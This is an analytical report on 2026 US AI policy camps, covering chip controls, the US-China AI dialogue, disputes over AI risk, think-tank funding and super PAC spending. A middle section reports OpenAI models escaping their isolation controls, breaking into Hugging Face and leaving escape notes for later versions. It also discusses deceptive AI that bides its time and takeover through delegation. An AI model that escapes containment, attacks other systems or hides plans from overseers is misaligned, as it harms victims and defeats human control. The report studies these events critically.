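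Leverage works only if the side that has it is willing to give something up. Someone who wants controls as a bargaining tool should want the president to be able to relax them in exchange for a verified agreement, while a China hawk who never wants Beijing to have the best chips should want a law that prevents the president from relaxing them. The June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act suits the hawk better, because it would make BIS wait at least two years before reclassifying the most advanced chips. Anthropic has written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", which also leaves little room for the equal deal that Salib thinks China would require.

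China also has leverage. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could again restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings added that many American data center components come from China. A threat to throttle Chinese AI might therefore slow American AI too.

The negotiators also have to decide whether to discuss chips and safety together, as Salib's strategy requires. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advised against this in May 2026, saying that separate meetings on chip exports might create a better atmosphere for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

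### The July letter and the September essay

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems doing AI research could make new models improve faster than people can check them. Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging because the companies had previously seemed set on Plan D, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably to the letter.

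IFP took the letter seriously. It saw evidence that AI companies were making progress toward automating their research, although Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had found no recent acceleration in capabilities. IFP considered the risks plausible but hard to measure. It complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover almost any policy, and warned against lightly giving up faster growth and new medical treatments.

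Under IFP's version of pacing, officials would first decide which kinds of automated AI research were likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff into selling existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also thought careful preparation could prevent an outcome it considered worse, such as a frightened public demanding a ban on new data centers.

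IFP also wanted the government to prepare for international cooperation. CAISI would lead a consortium with industry to develop ways of checking what a data center is doing. Auditors might, for example, measure how much power the center draws, since training produces large coordinated peaks that running a finished model usually doesn't. IFP pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had verified compliance with nuclear agreements while competing in everything else. In the same report, it asked Congress to pass the chip bills and tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

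IFP overlaps with the safety camp here because it accepts that the danger may justify slowing some research and that China may have to be part of the solution. But IFP wants to be able to slow down later, while Kokotajlo wants to slow down. IFP also favors a capable state, so we can infer little from its reply about what the Cato Institute, R Street or Americans for Prosperity would accept. Those three groups' positions on the letter, on Amodei's September essay and on talks with China are harder to establish.

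In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to an employee's, a step Anthropic promised to take unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally,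 democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei also used the competition argument, saying that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice America's lead. NDTV reports that he wanted democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible". He asked the government not to sell advanced chips to China and to act against smuggling and unauthorized distillation. These requests should have reassured anyone who objected to slowing down only because of China.

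They didn't persuade Trump, who said the United States couldn't afford to lose its lead. But he had been softer on China than Amodei over both chip sales and distillation. Taken together, these positions make little sense if the goal is a long head start. They fit better with leading through sales, or with keeping the trade truce and the supply of rare earths.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The parts of Amodei's essay meant to win over Washington had given Beijing a reason to reject the rest. Anyone who promises China hawks a permanent lead while asking China to cooperate will have trouble delivering both.

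### What the US and Chinese dialogue has produced

Despite rejecting a slowdown, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Rivals can easily start with that aim because neither government wants terrorists to have a powerful hacking tool.

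Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that when the two leaders met again in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold talks in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China has kept the words "artificial intelligence" and said it respects the American wording. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the two sides might discuss AI agents that nobody can control. The administration had therefore put loss of control on the agenda with China while opposing most binding rules on it at home.

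In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun. He expected the countries to compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). IFP had hoped for something more specific, with the two governments writing joint guidelines for automated AI research and discussing which verification technologies they would use.

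Little progress followed. China threatened countermeasures after the Commerce Department's November 16 rule on overseas data centers. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the formal talks planned for November took place or whether the incident channel was working by the end of the month.

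Chris McGuire, who signed the June letter on chip exports, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. He still saw some value in it as a way to build confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This suggests that not all China hawks oppose talks with China, at least when the talks require no concessions on chips.

The incident channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which incidents to share. The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement in the United States. Without one, American officials may have little to tell Beijing beyond what companies choose to disclose or investigators find.

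## What each camp says it fears from AI

The two American camps agree most easily about the danger that someone with bad intentions will steal or misuse a model. Washington and Beijing could agree to talk about AI for a similar reason, since neither wants terrorists to get hold of a powerful model. The two camps agree much less about AI that does harm without anyone asking it to, and about whether a law against such harm would make things worse.

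### Spies, terrorists and hackers

Groups in both camps worry that a rival state could steal AI models, and their reasons are compatible. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) want to keep rivals from obtaining American models, while safety groups fear what a thief could do with a model after removing its safeguards. Free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity have said much less about theft.

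Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and FAI both cited the misuse of AI for biological attacks and cyberattacks when they argued for government testing. The Center for AI Safety worried about careless people having access to dangerous AI abilities.

Dean Ball has explained his fears at greater length than almost anyone else on the market-oriented side. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is very concerned about AI, he said the risks of misuse were real. He also mocked the idea that lawsuits would deal with them: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them." A court can't compensate anyone for a pandemic. The criticism applies to R Street's permissionless innovation, which leaves the law to deal with harms as they arise. Ball thought AI companies had a responsibility to reduce the dangers that experts already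 understand well.

Ball thinks governments should usually react to problems instead of anticipating them, but he makes an exception for quantum computers. Mathematicians know that a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption and how to replace that encryption, so governments are right to start early. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same class. His rule fits the camps' agreements quite well. With DNA screening, people can name the danger and the company that could stop it, but nobody can yet do that for AI that escapes human control.

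### Why Ball doubts that AI will take over

Ball told 80,000 Hours that there was at least an 80 percent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and that current trends might produce it in five to ten years. He thought the chance of a model turning on humanity was quite low, but above zero.

His main argument is that an AI seeking resources and power would have little incentive to wage war, even if developers never fully solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims they intend. War is expensive and destroys much of what the winner hoped to take. Ball said the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses, and he thinks intelligent people tend to look for arrangements that benefit everyone involved. He concludes that a clever AI would make itself rich and secure by creating a lot of economic value.

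This argument holds only if taking things by force would destroy much of their value. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and an AI can earn 60 of them by doing useful work. If people control the army and the power stations, seizing everything might destroy 70 units and leave the AI with 30, so it does better by working. But if the AI already runs the army and the power stations, a seizure might destroy only 5 units and leave it with 95. Businesses prefer trade partly because they need customers and workers, and because governments would stop them from stealing. A superintelligence might not need anyone, and might be too powerful for anyone to stop.

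An AI with bad aims would also have good reason to cooperate while it was weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ball's co-author on the 2024 transparency proposals, told The Cognitive Revolution that developers might end up with a system that was "just playing along and biding its time". Ball partly concedes the point, saying it would be very hard to tell whether developers had solved alignment if AI was creating a lot of value either way. If so, people couldn't infer from years of good behavior what a model would do once it no longer needed them.

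Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, described how AI could take over without an uprising. Governments might let AI make more and more military decisions because it is faster than people and they fear that rivals will do the same. The AI would then control most of the means of violence. Ball answered from experience that the government struggles to get the military to use AI at all. He thought that connecting the military's equipment to a common system would take 15 or 20 years, and that no democratic leader would want to hand over control. He found autocracies harder to predict.

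*Delegation and Destruction*, by political scientist Francis Fukuyama, gives a reason to doubt that leaders would hold back. Fukuyama wrote that he used to dismiss the existential threat from AI because he assumed people could always switch a machine off, but he changed his mind after comparing AI agents to human subordinates. Every organization has to delegate, because people lower down know things their superiors don't and can act faster. The best armies give junior officers a lot of freedom and accept some loss of control in return. Leaders could end up handing everything to AI in the same way, through many small, sensible decisions, without ever deciding to do so.

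Ball is more convincing about speed. He doubts that AI could take over overnight, since it would need access to the physical world, and some of the Navy's nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks a shortage of computing power and diminishing returns will limit the gains. Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives Ball some support. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted a flood of AI propaganda and censorship by the middle of the decade. The technology arrived, but governments hardly used it, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had made the classic mistake of assuming someone would do whatever became possible. Still, Kokotajlo got so much else right about 2024 that Ball said he couldn't easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings.

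Slow adoption gives people time but doesn't remove the danger. Ball estimates that superintelligence could arrive in five to ten years and that the military could be fully connected in 15 to 20. If he is right, people would have perhaps a decade to learn to control these systems, and safety groups want laws to make sure they use that time.

### Whose power to fear

Ball acknowledges that people may still end up powerless if AI gains control the way businesses do. He said it would be "a really big problem" if OpenAI were worth around $50 trillion. He compared this to South Korea, where, by his rough figures, 30 families own companies responsible for 60 percent of the economy. He also worried that AI could do most of the thinking people are now paid to do, with the profits going to a few owners.

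Ball said he entered the field to defend open-source AI, because he thought spreading the technology widely would stop a few companies from dominating everyone else. In public, though, he mostly argued that open-source AI was good for innovation, since that made sense to people at the time. Safety groups also tailor their reasons to their audience. Anyone who compared Ball's published reasons with Kokotajlo's would have underestimated how much the two men agreed.

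Kokotajlo expects whoever controls a large number of superintelligent systems to control the country. Even if the companies keep control of their AI, he said, the result would be the "most insane concentration of power" in history (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*). He wants the government to make the largest companies slow down and move resources from automated AI research to serving customers and finding medical treatments. Ball wants the government to take only small steps until it is clearer what kind of business AI will be. He conceded that open-source AI might turn out to be a terrible idea.

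Both men also fear government power. In March 2026 Ball discussed the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same restrictions, but a new official later decided they were too burdensome. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the department ended the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies under a foreign rival's control.

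Ball also objected when the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without any specific legal power to block it. He called the arrangement "informal" and "highly improvised", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Kokotajlo similarly fears that a government could nationalize the AI companies, and Encode, a safety group, lists the erosion of liberty among its concerns. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead warned the White House that the presidency could lose power to an out-of-control AI.

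Ball's later statements warrant more caution. In June 2026 he left FAI for OpenAI, where he leads a team called Strategic Futures, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). He gave the warning about a $50 trillion OpenAI before he joined the company.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

Free-market groups most often name regulation as the danger. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an early advocate of a pause on state AI laws, argued in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* that the state's lawmakers had rushed to regulate AI and were left scrambling to fix their mistakes. The Abundance Institute, where Neil Chilson leads work on AI, signed the January 2026 letter asking Congress to temporarily preempt state AI laws. IFP shares some of this concern, as its reply to the July letter on pacing AI development showed.

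Ball fears that a rule written too early will lock the industry into a bad form and bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. His example is an AI that can learn new skills on the job. If developers achieve this by giving a model a much longer memory for text, regulators can treat it much like today's models. If the model instead keeps changing its own weights as it works, safety tests done before its release may soon be of little use in judging it. Ball didn't want the law to assume either outcome. He said that even being 60 or 70 percent sure of how AI would develop wouldn't be enough for him to recommend policies that affect many people.

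Wiblin replied that the situation will never be clear, so waiting for clarity may mean acting too late. Lawmakers could pass modest rules early, see what happens and revise them. This works only if they follow through, and Congress rarely revisits its technology laws. Thierer's example is more encouraging than he intended, because Colorado did replace its law.

Better evidence can also persuade a skeptic to accept a rule. Ball opposed SB 1047. He then tried OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons through a problem before answering, and concluded that dangerous abilities might be closer than he had thought. He later told 80,000 Hours he was "quite supportive" of SB 53, the bill's weaker successor, though he still disliked defining the law's reach by the computing power used in training.

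Safety groups rarely list slower progress among the harms they fear, but they don't consider it good in itself. Kokotajlo's plan to move resources toward customers and medicine would slow the growth of AI's abilities while letting people get more use out of existing AI.

### Agreeing without the same forecast

In July 2025, researchers with very different expectations about AI spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. That November, two of the participants and three other researchers published the article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement.

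Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Their main dispute is over "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

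Five of the agreements are predictions. All five authors thought that:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.
- Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before that year.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

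The other six points are about what people should do. The paper doesn't give separate reasons for every one, but it is easy to see why someone with either forecast would accept each of them.

| What they agreed | Reason if strong AGI comes soon | Reason if it comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, so research should continue and nobody should rely on alignment alone | Other safeguards may fail against superhuman AI | Current models already misbehave in ways that tests miss |
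| Current AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems | AI with hidden aims could use its position to gain more power | Unreliable AI could cause a serious accident |
| Developers should disclose safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers | Outsiders would get some warning of a dangerous model | Outsiders could check whether a company's claims are true |
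| Governments need experts who can follow and test AI | Officials may have little time to react | Officials need to understand gradual effects on work and security |
| Wider use of AI is generally good | Defenders can prepare for stronger systems | The economic benefits come from use |
| Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | A company could build superintelligence without oversight | Secrecy would hide ordinary accidents and abuses too |

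Kapoor and Narayanan don't have to believe in superintelligence to want an outsider to check a company's safety claims. People can support a measure that helps in either future without first agreeing on which one is coming. They can't put off that argument when judging a long pause in AI development, because a pause might prevent a catastrophe if Kokotajlo is right but would mostly delay useful products if Kapoor and Narayanan are right.

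The article is better evidence about forecasts than about politics. None of its authors works for a deregulatory think tank, and they supported mandatory transparency and regular audits, which is further than most market-oriented groups have gone. A libertarian could share Kapoor and Narayanan's expectations and still oppose every mandate on the list.

### What the 2026 break-ins changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed smaller incidents in which their models reached outside networks during tests, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

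The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the American Action Forum's daily column called the news "slightly chilling" and said that "doing nothing seems untenable". The group's *The Hugging Face Incident* also suggested that AI might be close to improving itself without human help. The group had wanted a national AI law since at least 2025, but it now gave an AI's unauthorized behavior as a reason for Congress to act. It also wanted a more open approach than the administration's habit of summoning companies and punishing them in private, a criticism similar to Ball's complaint about Mythos.

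*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), called the attack an early example of AI that had "gone rogue". It described as reassuring that the models' weights had stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut the models down if all else failed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond of FAI similarly distinguishes AI that merely misbehaves from truly rogue AI, which has left its servers and is trying to evade human control.

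The distinction is useful but less reassuring than it sounds. To pull the plug, someone has to notice the problem and find the right computers. OpenAI's models were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them, according to a Reuters report cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Reuters also reported that one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The company must also be willing to act. *Can we just pull the plug?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that predicts human extinction from AI, argues that companies dislike switching off a source of revenue and have explained away earlier warnings. FAI's reassurance also depends on the weights staying where they are, which gives it another reason to support strong security at AI laboratories.

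Other writers on the pro-technology side moved less. In November 2026, two longtime critics of environmental alarmism wrote in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* that they saw little evidence of AIs acting "of their own volition". They still wanted companies and governments to prepare for accidents and misuse, because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen found the attack's limited harm reassuring. Alexander compared this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. He is right that later cases could be worse than a mild first one, but the first case doesn't show how bad they will be.

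It is unclear whether the attack changed the views of Thierer, Chilson, or anyone at the Cato Institute or Americans for Prosperity. Elsewhere on the right, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, granted that "AI doomers" calling for more oversight "have a point".

The attack also weakens Ball's argument about incentives. He imagined an AI that wants power and concludes that commerce is the best way to get it. OpenAI's models broke into another company because they expected to find something there that would help them do well on a test. Alexander argues that safety researchers had predicted just this kind of behavior, because training an AI to complete tasks can teach it to pursue success in ways its developers never intended. The conditions were unusual, since the test was about hacking and OpenAI had turned off some of the models'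 safeguards. Ball could also reply that a wiser AI would have realized the theft wasn't worth the trouble. But if less wise systems can already do this much damage, people need protection from them before any wiser ones arrive.

After July, FAI accepted that AI had acted against its developers' intentions, which is half of the definition of loss of control, but it still thought people could have stopped OpenAI's models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the incidents as a sign that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

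### Where the fears overlap

In the table, "free-market groups" means Americans for Prosperity, R Street, the Cato Institute, the Abundance Institute and the American Action Forum. "Little said" doesn't mean a group denies the danger.

| Harm | Free-market groups | FAI, IFP and Ball | Safety groups and Kokotajlo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a rival state | Little said | Yes | Yes | Shared, except by the free-market groups |
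| Biological and cyber misuse | Some concern about cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Loss of control | American Action Forum wants Congress to act; others unclear | FAI and IFP take it seriously; Ball thinks a takeover unlikely | Yes; a main fear for FLI and Kokotajlo | Disputed |
| Too much power in companies | Little said | Ball: yes | Kokotajlo: yes | Shared by Ball and Kokotajlo, who dispute the remedy |
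| Too much power in government | Yes, mainly through regulation | Ball: yes | Kokotajlo and Encode: yes | Shared, but they dispute the remedy |
| Slower progress because of regulation | Yes, often the main fear | Yes | Rarely named | Mostly held by the market-oriented side |

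## Funders, staff and campaign money

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) have worked with safety groups more often than other market-oriented groups have. Both have also taken money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. Critics on the right say that such donors bought conservative support. If they are correct, a letter signed by people from both camps may show only that the signers share a funder.

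### The grants

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $552,500 grant to FAI for research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". In July 2024 it recommended another $423,500, which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* calls an "exit grant". Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplies much of the money that Open Philanthropy directs.

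IFP received almost 12 times as much, though Open Philanthropy filed the money under innovation policy, not AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records $2,215,000 in October 2021 for work on subjects such as immigration and scientific research. Three more grants in 2023, worth $9,341,660 over three years, were for general support, which a think tank can spend on any of its work, including AI.

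The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) publishes a list of its donors, without amounts or dates. The list includes two funders of AI safety, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and several conservative foundations. Corporate supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chip company Qualcomm. Nvidia isn't named, but the list is incomplete. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a single grant of $1.7 million for work on the federal government, which was larger than Open Philanthropy's two grants to FAI combined.

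FAI's list also includes Stand Together Trust, part of the network of groups around Charles Koch. Koch also co-founded Americans for Prosperity, which fought the GAIN AI Act. The following year, two of FAI's staff asked Congress for tougher chip controls, so the two groups evidently disagreed despite receiving money from the same network.

The donors of Americans for Prosperity, R Street, the Abundance Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) are harder to trace, because American nonprofits like these don't have to name their donors publicly. This makes any comparison lopsided, since critics can search FAI's donor list for suspicious names but can't do the same for a group that doesn't publish one.

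### "Propaganda money"

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a few philanthropists. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In the poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

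The poll is weak evidence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much American philanthropists spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement many of these donors belong to), also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. A campaign about human extinction would probably not produce those fears. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum saw unprecedented risks in AI.

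Sacks was complaining about public opinion, while The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a narrower charge about conservatives. It alleges that two people working at the Center for AI Safety incorporated the populist group Humans First without advertising the connection. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The article also says the group recruited an associate of Steve Bannon as a co-founder. If this account is accurate, conservatives who joined had good reason to feel misled about who started the group.

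But the same article concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration, already distrusted AI, and that the organizers had "harvested" these views instead of creating them. Bannon also had his own quarrel with Sacks. He told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than any conflicts of interest. In any case, Humans First is populist, so its origins reveal little about why a deregulatory think tank would support DNA screening.

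Nvidia made a similar accusation in Congress shortly before the Senate voted on the GAIN AI Act in October 2025. Its lobbyists portrayed the bill as the work of "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jim Banks, might have wanted to keep American chips from China regardless of what safety donors wanted. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

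Safety donors looked for allies on the right. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for American AI policy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024 that his team had searched for promising right-of-center groups for years. Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but he said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that too few groups were worth funding.

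This supports part of the accusation, since the donors wanted conservative help and were willing to pay for it. It also suggests that money alone couldn't get them that help. If a grant could turn an ordinary conservative think tank into a good AI safety group, Muehlhauser's team would have had plenty of candidates for funding.

### Before and after the money

If a group supported safety measures only because a donor paid it to, its support should fade when the money stops. FAI offers a partial test of this. It grew out of Lincoln Network and took its present name and form in 2023, the year it received its first Open Philanthropy grant. Any new interest in AI safety that year could have come from the grant or from the wider changes in the organization.

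FAI's record after the exit grant is more informative. In October 2024, three months after the grant, it republished the transparency proposals by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo. In May 2025, it asked Congress to fund AI testing while the new administration was cutting the agency responsible for that testing. In June 2026, it helped organize the letter on DNA screening. If FAI had taken these positions only for the money, it would have had little reason to keep promoting them, especially while Sacks was attacking AI "doomers".

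A month before FAI's exit grant, Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation was leaving several areas of work, so the grant probably doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy had lost patience with FAI's views. The announcement and Muehlhauser's later comment suggest that Good Ventures was becoming choosier about conservative groups, although neither man gave this as the reason the FAI grants ended.

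But FAI may not have stopped receiving money from AI safety funders in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a grant round in the second half of that year, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another major AI safety funder. FAI doesn't date its support from the fund, so some of it may have arrived after Open Philanthropy left. Anthropic's support is also undated.

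It is harder to test whether Open Philanthropy's funding influenced IFP, because Open Philanthropy backed it from the start and there is no earlier record to compare. The three years of general support recommended in 2023 would have lasted until about 2026, leaving little time to see what IFP does without it.

Market-oriented groups with known safety funding have signed more of the joint letters than their peers, and this is the pattern that looks worst for FAI and IFP. Donor influence would produce it, but so would donors choosing groups that already agreed with them, and the dates can't fully distinguish these explanations. FAI's continued opposition to many state AI laws doesn't settle the question either, because a safety donor looking for a conservative ally would want one that other conservatives still trusted.

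Funding can also influence policy debates without changing anyone's mind. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year, Open Philanthropy's two grants to FAI would pay for nearly five years of work. Someone at FAI who already worried about AI could then write about it full time instead of working on permits or government software. The opinion would be sincere, but Congress would hear it more often because of the grants.

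### Caleb Watney and Dean Ball

Both staff and money move between these organizations. On July 9, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, IFP's co-founder and co-chief executive, had joined as managing director of public policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He had managed IFP's work on AI. He now oversees Coefficient Giving's grants for American AI policy, which he took over from Muehlhauser, and a fund for economic growth and abundance.

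Watney started on the free-market side as a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a technology fellow at R Street. He later worked at the center-left Progressive Policy Institute. His career could explain some of the agreement between the camps without any secret deal, since he would know people on both sides and how to talk to them. But he is also a former leader of one of the funder's largest policy grantees, and he now helps decide who gets its money. Other groups that want grants may start to sound more like IFP, whether or not he wants them to.

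IFP published its long report on slowing automated AI research a month after Watney left. Given its length, the report was probably under way while he was still there, so its timing is not strong evidence of the funder's influence.

Ball has worked in even more places, and by the time he joined OpenAI he had connections to free-market research, a Republican administration and AI safety. The Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball* lists among his earlier posts a research job at Mercatus, a fellowship at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, and advisory jobs at the National Science Foundation and the White House. He was a part-time fellow at FAI while at Mercatus, and became a senior fellow at FAI after leaving the government in 2025. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also lists him as an adviser in *Dean Ball*.

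Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026. He thought AI companies were likely to shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and perhaps make them outright, so he had to work inside one to develop his ideas further. OpenAI had approached him about the job. He kept a nonresident fellowship at FAI, so one of FAI's fellows is employed by OpenAI, a corporate supporter of FAI. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, FAI's leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), called the move "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit".

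Ball wrote that OpenAI wouldn't approve his newsletter in advance and that he could disagree with the company in public. He made exceptions for confidential plans and for lawsuits that his job might legally prevent him from discussing. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed that November, may be one of those lawsuits.

Within two weeks of Dean Ball starting at OpenAI, a senior official in the Trump administration, his former employer, attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). In August, Ball launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a post about how society should change to preserve individual rights. That concern is close to the worry about concentrated power he had shared with Kokotajlo two years earlier, before he worked for either the White House or OpenAI.

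### The super PACs

The camps' donors fought each other most openly in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It wanted to replace state AI laws with one light federal framework. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to federal regulators. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

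AI safety advocates responded with Public First, co-founded by ARI's president, Brad Carson. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Public First Action, part of the same effort, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Some of the other donors are secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

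The figures below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
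| Alex Bores's House primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate than Public First's isn't good evidence that its spending helped candidates win. Public First spent about three times as much per candidate and entered harder races. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future. Public First did better with Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

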